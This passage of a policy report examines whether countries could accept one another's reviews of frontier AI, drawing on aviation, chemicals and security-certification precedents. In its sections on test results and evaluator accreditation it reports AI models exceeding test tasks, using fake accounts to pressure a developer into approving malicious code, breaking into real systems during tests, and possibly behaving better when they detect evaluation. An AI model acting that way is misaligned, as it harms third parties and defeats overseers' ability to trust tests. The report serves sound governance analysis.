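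EASA decided to stop relying on the FAA's assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX. In April 2019 it set four conditions for returning the aircraft to service. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself and complete its own wider review, investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, and pilots had to be adequately trained. In addition to MCAS, European engineers reviewed the rest of the flight control system and how crews respond to several alarms at once. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

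Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors, activates only once per event and never overpowers a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The FAA allowed flights again on 18 November 2020. Brazil followed a week later, but EASA waited until 27 January 2021, 70 days after the FAA. EASA let crews switch off a distracting false alarm, temporarily barred the aircraft from some precision landings and got Boeing to agree to add a further source of sensor data. China did not issue its conditions for a return until December 2021.

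EASA's extra review delayed the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service in Europe by another ten weeks and confirmed most of the FAA's solution. It also allowed European officials to explain their decision from their own evidence, which mattered after crashes that killed 346 people. The agreement between the European Union and the United States stayed in force throughout. EASA continued to accept American findings on other products, though it examined later Boeing designs, including the 777X, more closely.

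### What acceptance depends on

The more a country accepts from abroad, the closer the two countries' standards have to be. Medicines agencies can share a review even when their rules are only broadly similar, because each still makes its decision under its own law. A country that accepts a foreign certificate is accepting a judgement, so the two countries have to agree beforehand on what that judgement means. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement found this difficult above the lower assurance levels and reduced what they recognised. Aviation authorities' rules only have to be equivalent, not identical, but they need experts to find the differences and decide which ones matter.

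Competent assessors need supervision from someone who can remove their status. Inspectors check chemicals laboratories, and international evaluators check the inspectors every ten years. Evaluations that far apart may miss a programme that declines after losing staff or money, so the more frequent audits of individual studies also matter. The FAA's difficulties with the 737 MAX show a different gap. Its foreign partners had agreed procedures for checking the FAA, but the critical work took place inside Boeing. A country that relies on another's approval has to know who did the checking and who employs them.

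An authority that relies on another country's review also has to be able to see the evidence. The chemicals system provides the best access, because an inspector can compare a finished study with the original records. In Project Orbis, the company gives its permission at the start, so reviewers do not have to negotiate access after they become suspicious. Common Criteria publishes a report with each certificate, but the laboratory's full findings usually stay confidential. Countries can reasonably accept less evidence when a mistake would be easy to reverse, which is not true of approving an airliner with a fault in its controls.

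Some faults appear only after approval, so authorities have to tell one another about accidents and newly found weaknesses. In 2017 researchers discovered that certain security chips made by Infineon, used in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, produced encryption keys that an attacker could break. The chips had Common Criteria certificates at levels well above the general limit for mutual recognition. The researchers told Infineon in February, but Estonia learned of the problem only when they contacted its government at the end of August. A second evaluation before the sale might also have missed the flaw, but a prompt warning would have given Estonia about six more months to replace the keys.

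A right to withdraw recognition works best when a country can apply it to a single study, product or laboratory. If EASA had been forced in 2019 to accept either all American approvals or none, it would have had a strong reason to hesitate, because European airlines depended on thousands of other Boeing aircraft. A country also needs some experts of its own to judge when to withdraw and what to ask for afterwards. EASA could re-examine the 737 MAX because it had kept its own engineers and test pilots while mostly relying on the FAA. Without them, it could still have grounded the aircraft, but it would have had to rely on someone else's judgment about when to let it fly again.

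## What could be recognised for frontier AI

For frontier AI, a country could accept another country's test results, accreditation of evaluators, protocol reviews or approvals. It would still make most of the judgements itself if it accepted a test result, but would leave nearly all of them to the other country if it accepted an approval.

| What a country would accept | What exists today | What is missing |
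| --- | --- | --- |
| Test result | Shared guidance on automated tests, and some joint testing | Common methods for agents and safeguards, inspection of testers, any duty to accept results |
| Evaluator's accreditation | Experienced evaluators, both public and private | An accrediting body and agreed criteria |
| Review of a protocol | A few non-binding reviews of developers' evidence | Common questions and reliable access to the evidence |
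| Approval | No approvals of developers' protocols | Legal authority, published criteria, an agreed level of risk |

### Test results

Chemicals regulators accept foreign data because laboratories follow the same methods and inspectors check that they do. The Network's July 2026 guidance is a start on common methods for AI institutes, but it leaves out agents and safeguards. Nobody inspects an institute to check whether its logs support its published scores.

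The results easiest to accept from another country save the least work. An Australian institute could rerun an automated benchmark on a downloadable model in a few days, so it would gain little by taking Singapore's score on trust. A trial with human novices can take several weeks and needs specialists whom many institutes do not have. Accepting another country's trial would save far more work, but an institute without those specialists would struggle to tell whether the trial was done well.

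A further problem, which toxicity studies do not have, is that an AI model may behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. The UK institute's cyber tests of Mythos 5 in July led to a dispute about this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

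Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Training could have improved, or the models could have detected that they were in a test. A foreign government could accept the newer models' scores as an accurate record of the test and still not know how the models would behave with customers. It would do better to accept the data but interpret it itself, as chemicals regulators do.

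### Accreditation of evaluators

A government could also recognise an evaluator as competent and rely on its findings. Accreditation is formal confirmation of that competence by a body that can withdraw it. If several governments recognised the same accreditation, a developer could hire one accredited evaluator and send them all the same report. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to be qualified and independent, but no two governments are known to have agreed on how to accredit them.

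An accrediting body would first have to decide how much independence is enough. Before Mythos 5.1 was released in September, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR took no payment, which removed one conflict of interest. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR could run a few tests of its own over ten business days, half the time that the EU Code sets for most outside tests. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before both published it. METR disclosed all this and called the assessment preliminary. The arrangement may be adequate for a preliminary assessment, but it would be a weak basis for a result that other governments had to accept.

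The body would also have to check that evaluators can run dangerous tests safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. If several countries had accepted that partner's accreditation, they could all have relied on tests with the same fault.

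### Reviews of a protocol

The most detailed public reviews of a frontier developer's safety evidence come from METR, not from a government. They assess Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development.

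The next report, in August, fared better, but METR did not accept all of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A second government might care more about the disagreement than the agreement, because a protocol's precautions usually depend on its thresholds. If it had recognised Anthropic's own conclusion about the threshold, it would have had no reason to ask whether further precautions were due.

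Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that reviewers have firm enough methods for such questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

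If Cotra is right, a review of these risks is largely the judgement of the people who wrote it, and a different team could reasonably disagree. This applies less to other parts of a protocol, such as the security of model weights, where auditors can draw on long experience with other computer systems. A government could therefore rely a good deal on a foreign review of weight security but treat a foreign review of loss-of-control risk as one expert opinion. The cancer-drug agencies already share analysis without committing to the same conclusions.

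### Approvals

No government has approved a frontier developer's safety protocol, so there is nothing yet to recognise. The closest things to an approval are the US commerce secretary's June decisions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the European Commission's power to make a developer's commitments binding.

To recognise each other's approvals, two governments would both need the legal power to grant them, and would have to agree roughly on how much risk is acceptable. Aviation authorities can rely on each other because their rules require nearly the same level of safety, whereas the main AI laws let developers set that level.

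The countries that might approve protocols also differ from those where the developers are based. Most of the leading closed models are American, but President Trump's June order on frontier models rules out using its voluntary access scheme to create mandatory licences. The European Union is more likely to produce something like an approval. If Britain accepted it, it would be relying on the EU's judgement of a company based elsewhere, and would have no approval of its own to offer in return.

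### Openings in current agreements and laws

Britain and Canada have come closest to an official commitment. On 13 October 2026 they renewed a May 2024 partnership between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

The wording covers security practices and does not mention test results or approvals. At its most useful, such recognition might mean that a company that protects its model weights to a Canadian standard also satisfies a British one. It might also mean only that each government endorses the other's advice. The two governments will share sensitive reports through Five Eyes intelligence channels where appropriate, but have agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations.

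Britain and Canada would still be a sensible first pair to try recognition. They are close allies, their institutes have worked together for two years, and Canada is home to one frontier developer, Cohere, which has a memorandum with the British government. But neither country can give the other access to the strongest American or Chinese models.

*Article 39 of the EU AI Act* provides for cross-border recognition in binding law, but for checks on high-risk AI systems rather than reviews of frontier developers' safety protocols. The Act requires some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems, to be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose. Article 39 lets the EU authorise a body in another country to do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the requirements for European notified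 bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. A Canadian laboratory could then check a biometric system for the European market.

The laboratory could not use Article 39 to review a frontier developer's protocol, because the AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models directly, without notified bodies. The article is still a useful precedent, since it requires an agreement between governments as well as a competent assessor. An American or British institute would need a separate legal basis before its work on a frontier model could replace the AI Office's.

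California's SB 53 allows a third kind of recognition, for *incident reports*. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated text, and does so, counts as complying with California's reporting rules. A developer that makes the declaration but does not follow the text violates California law.

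This is a revocable form of equivalence. Suppose the federal government adopted a 15-day reporting deadline like California's and later extended it to 60 days. The state office would have to revoke the designation once the federal rules no longer met its conditions. The federal rules need not require reports to California, however, so recognising them might save developers some paperwork but leave the state unaware of accidents. Congress has passed no comparable law so far, and the clause does not cover foreign rules or the review of protocols.

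Incident reports are easier to recognise than approvals because they consist mostly of facts, such as when a model escaped and what it damaged. Two speakers at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September supported some of the groundwork. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted systems that report and classify incidents quickly and accurately (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

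### Recognition between Brussels and London

The most detailed proposal for two particular institutions is *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, March 2025), a policy brief from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It lists ways for the EU AI Office and the UK institute to work together, including mutual recognition of evaluation results. It also suggests consistent accreditation for evaluation developers and a clear policy on which institution evaluates which systems. The two could begin with a memorandum of understanding.

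The UK institute and the AI Office could divide the work to suit their different strengths. The UK institute could lead on new test methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the AI Office worked on standard methods and on fitting them into regulation. Thurnherr and colleagues thought the British tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help both the AI Office and developers that must show they comply with the AI Act.

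The brief also lists cases in which the two institutions should work separately, including evaluations that need very sensitive information or special access to a model, and risk thresholds that reflect domestic priorities. Where methods are uncertain, it suggests that both institutions interpret the same evaluation to see whether they agree. Pre-release tests for severe risks often fall into one or more of these cases, so recognition would probably start with less sensitive tests of models already on sale.

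When the brief came out, the AI Office had done no technical evaluations and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now enforce them but has a small staff, so British test results would be more useful to it than they were in 2025. The UK institute could also benefit if the AI Office used its legal powers to obtain evidence that developers would not give voluntarily, although the Commission would need a suitable confidentiality arrangement before sharing any of it.

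### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a much larger scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. Its inspectors would check whether a jurisdiction has adequate rules for AI developers and enforces them. Other countries could enforce the scheme by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and by restricting exports to those jurisdictions of what developers need, such as advanced chips. The scheme draws on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

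This kind of certification would add the supervision that recognition lacks today. Each country would supervise its own developers, and the international inspectors would supervise the countries, much as the OECD's evaluators check national inspection programmes for chemicals laboratories. A small country would then not have to judge the American or Chinese system by itself.

The United States would be the hardest case. Federal review there is mostly voluntary, so inspectors applying a demanding standard might have to refuse it a certificate. Other countries would then be expected to turn away products that depend on American AI, at great cost to themselves. They would be tempted to lower the standard until the United States passed, and the certificate would then provide little assurance. The proposal is more plausible if the largest developers' home countries first adopt binding rules.

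### An international institution and American opposition

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

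The signatories did not propose that the institution approve protocols or that countries recognise each other's approvals. Verification by a shared body could still make recognition easier, because every member would rely on the same inspectors. Five of the Network's ten members were on the list that day: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The United Kingdom, the United States and China were not, though other leaders could still endorse the appeal.

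The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron wanted stronger oversight but also wanted every region to be able to scrutinise the systems it uses. A government can want stronger oversight and still be reluctant to accept a foreign review in place of its own.

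American developers were more favourable than their president. At the Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for common global standards for testing models and for systems that let states assess frontier capabilities and verify commitments. Altman also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Their support would help an institution get voluntary access to models, but the September dispute over British testing showed that willing companies may still withhold a model when the White House asks.

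Without American participation, an institution could evaluate downloadable models, design common forms for incident reports and lend experts to countries that have few, but it could not compel an American company to share its internal records. Its members might manage this together if they all made such access a condition of selling in their markets, and the European Union already has some of the necessary law.

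### What a country loses without a second review

The strongest reason for a country to keep its own review is that the first reviewer may have missed something. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each reviewer catches a serious flaw 70% of the time. A single review then misses 30% of serious flaws, while two independent reviews both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). By recognising the first review instead of doing its own, the second country would let through more than three times as many serious flaws.

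Two institutes that share methods are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that, for half of the flaws, both institutes miss exactly the same ones. The second review then catches nothing new in that half, and the pair still misses 30% of it. The pair misses 9% of the other half, where the reviews are independent, and 19.5% overall. The second review therefore catches half as many additional flaws as it would if the institutes were fully independent.

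A second review also brings more false alarms. If either reviewer can stop a release, and each wrongly objects to 10% of sound models independently of the other, two reviews will stop 19% of sound models (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The table applies these rates, under the same assumptions, to 100 models, 20 of which have a serious flaw.

| | One review | Two independent reviews | Two reviews with the same blind spots for half the flaws |
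| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed models that get through, out of 20 | 6 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Sound models stopped, out of 80 | 8 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

If the reviewers are independent, the second review stops 4.2 more flawed models and 7.2 more sound ones, or fewer than two sound models for each flawed one. If they share blind spots, the ratio rises to more than three. The second review is worth having in both cases if a false alarm means two extra weeks of testing and a missed flaw could help someone start an epidemic. But if only two models in 100 were seriously flawed, even independent reviewers would stop about 21 more sound models for each extra flawed one. A country might then reasonably accept the first review for models that are only slightly stronger than those already on sale.

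The second country could also spend its time on whatever the first reviewer left out, or repeat a random fifth of the reviews. Repeating a fifth would lower the share of missed flaws only from 30% to 25.8%, but it would help reveal careless reviewers and give reviewers who knew about the checks a reason to be more careful.

Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and in July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the first search had missed, which included a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This example concerns a company checking itself, but it suggests that preparing a file for an outsider can expose mistakes. A country that recognises a foreign review should therefore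 ask for the full file, even if it seldom reads one.

### Lenient approvers and political pressure

If ten countries accept one another's approvals, a developer needs approval from only one, so the country with the loosest thresholds would decide what reaches all ten markets, even if the other nine are strict. A poor country might compete for fees and investment by approving quickly.

The countries could prevent this by recognising only the home government's approval or having an international body assign the reviewer, so that the developer cannot choose. They could also set a minimum standard and let each member refuse an individual approval without leaving the agreement. Keeping national systems separate does not remove the problem. Thurnherr and colleagues warned that fragmented rules increase the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between jurisdictions.

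However, leaving approval to the home government gives the decision to the officials under the most pressure. Finding a successful developer's protocol inadequate may help a foreign rival. Officials can also be pressed to rule against a company that has fallen out with their government. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Another country would have had trouble telling whether a refusal reflected a technical danger or a political quarrel.

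Published criteria and written reasons would make political decisions easier to spot, as would separating the technical findings from the verdict. A foreign government could then accept that an American team had found no way around a model's biological safeguards, and decide for itself whether that was enough. These measures would help little if officials pressured the technical team, so the recognising country also needs some experts of its own.

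Host governments also face pressure. The United States could threaten tariffs against a medium-sized country that refused an American model, and the country might give way. It could resist more easily if it had already agreed with other countries on when to suspend recognition, because each could then point to a common rule. Assigning the review to an international body would spread the pressure further, but the body's largest members could still threaten its budget.

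### Evidence that does not travel

Chemical laboratory inspectors can see the original records, but a frontier developer's most important records are often secret. METR's work on Anthropic in late 2026 shows how much can depend on such records.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

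The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably, however carefully it read. The reviewers could warn it of this, but it could not have assessed the withheld examples itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

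The reason for the low rating also limits how long anyone could rely on it. If a model is safe mostly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, a stronger successor needs a new assessment. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within weeks of the August report and Mythos 5.2 in November. A government that recognised the conclusion without an expiry date would soon have applied it to models the reviewers had not assessed.

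A larger investigation the following month produced even less evidence that others could use. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

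The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. Parliament therefore has to take the evaluators' word for much of the evidence. It remains unclear what Anthropic would show the UK institute, which has handled secret material from developers for years.

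Even a careful public summary can leave the wrong impression. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared two versions of what Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions could be accurate, but a reviewer deciding whether Anthropic was close to a limit of two would have needed the private one.

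Evaluators can at least disclose when secret evidence matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A foreign government could use such a report with more confidence because it could follow most of the reasoning. After reading the November assessment, it would instead know that it had to ask for more information.

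Governments have ways to share the rest of the evidence. Britain and Canada can use Five Eyes channels, but Japan, Kenya and most of Europe cannot. A developer could give each foreign reviewer written permission in advance, as drug companies do for agencies that review cancer drugs. If it feared leaks, it could let officials read the records at its offices without taking copies. Its home government might still forbid such access for classified tests or under export controls. The recognising country could accept only conclusions whose evidence its own staff had been able to read.
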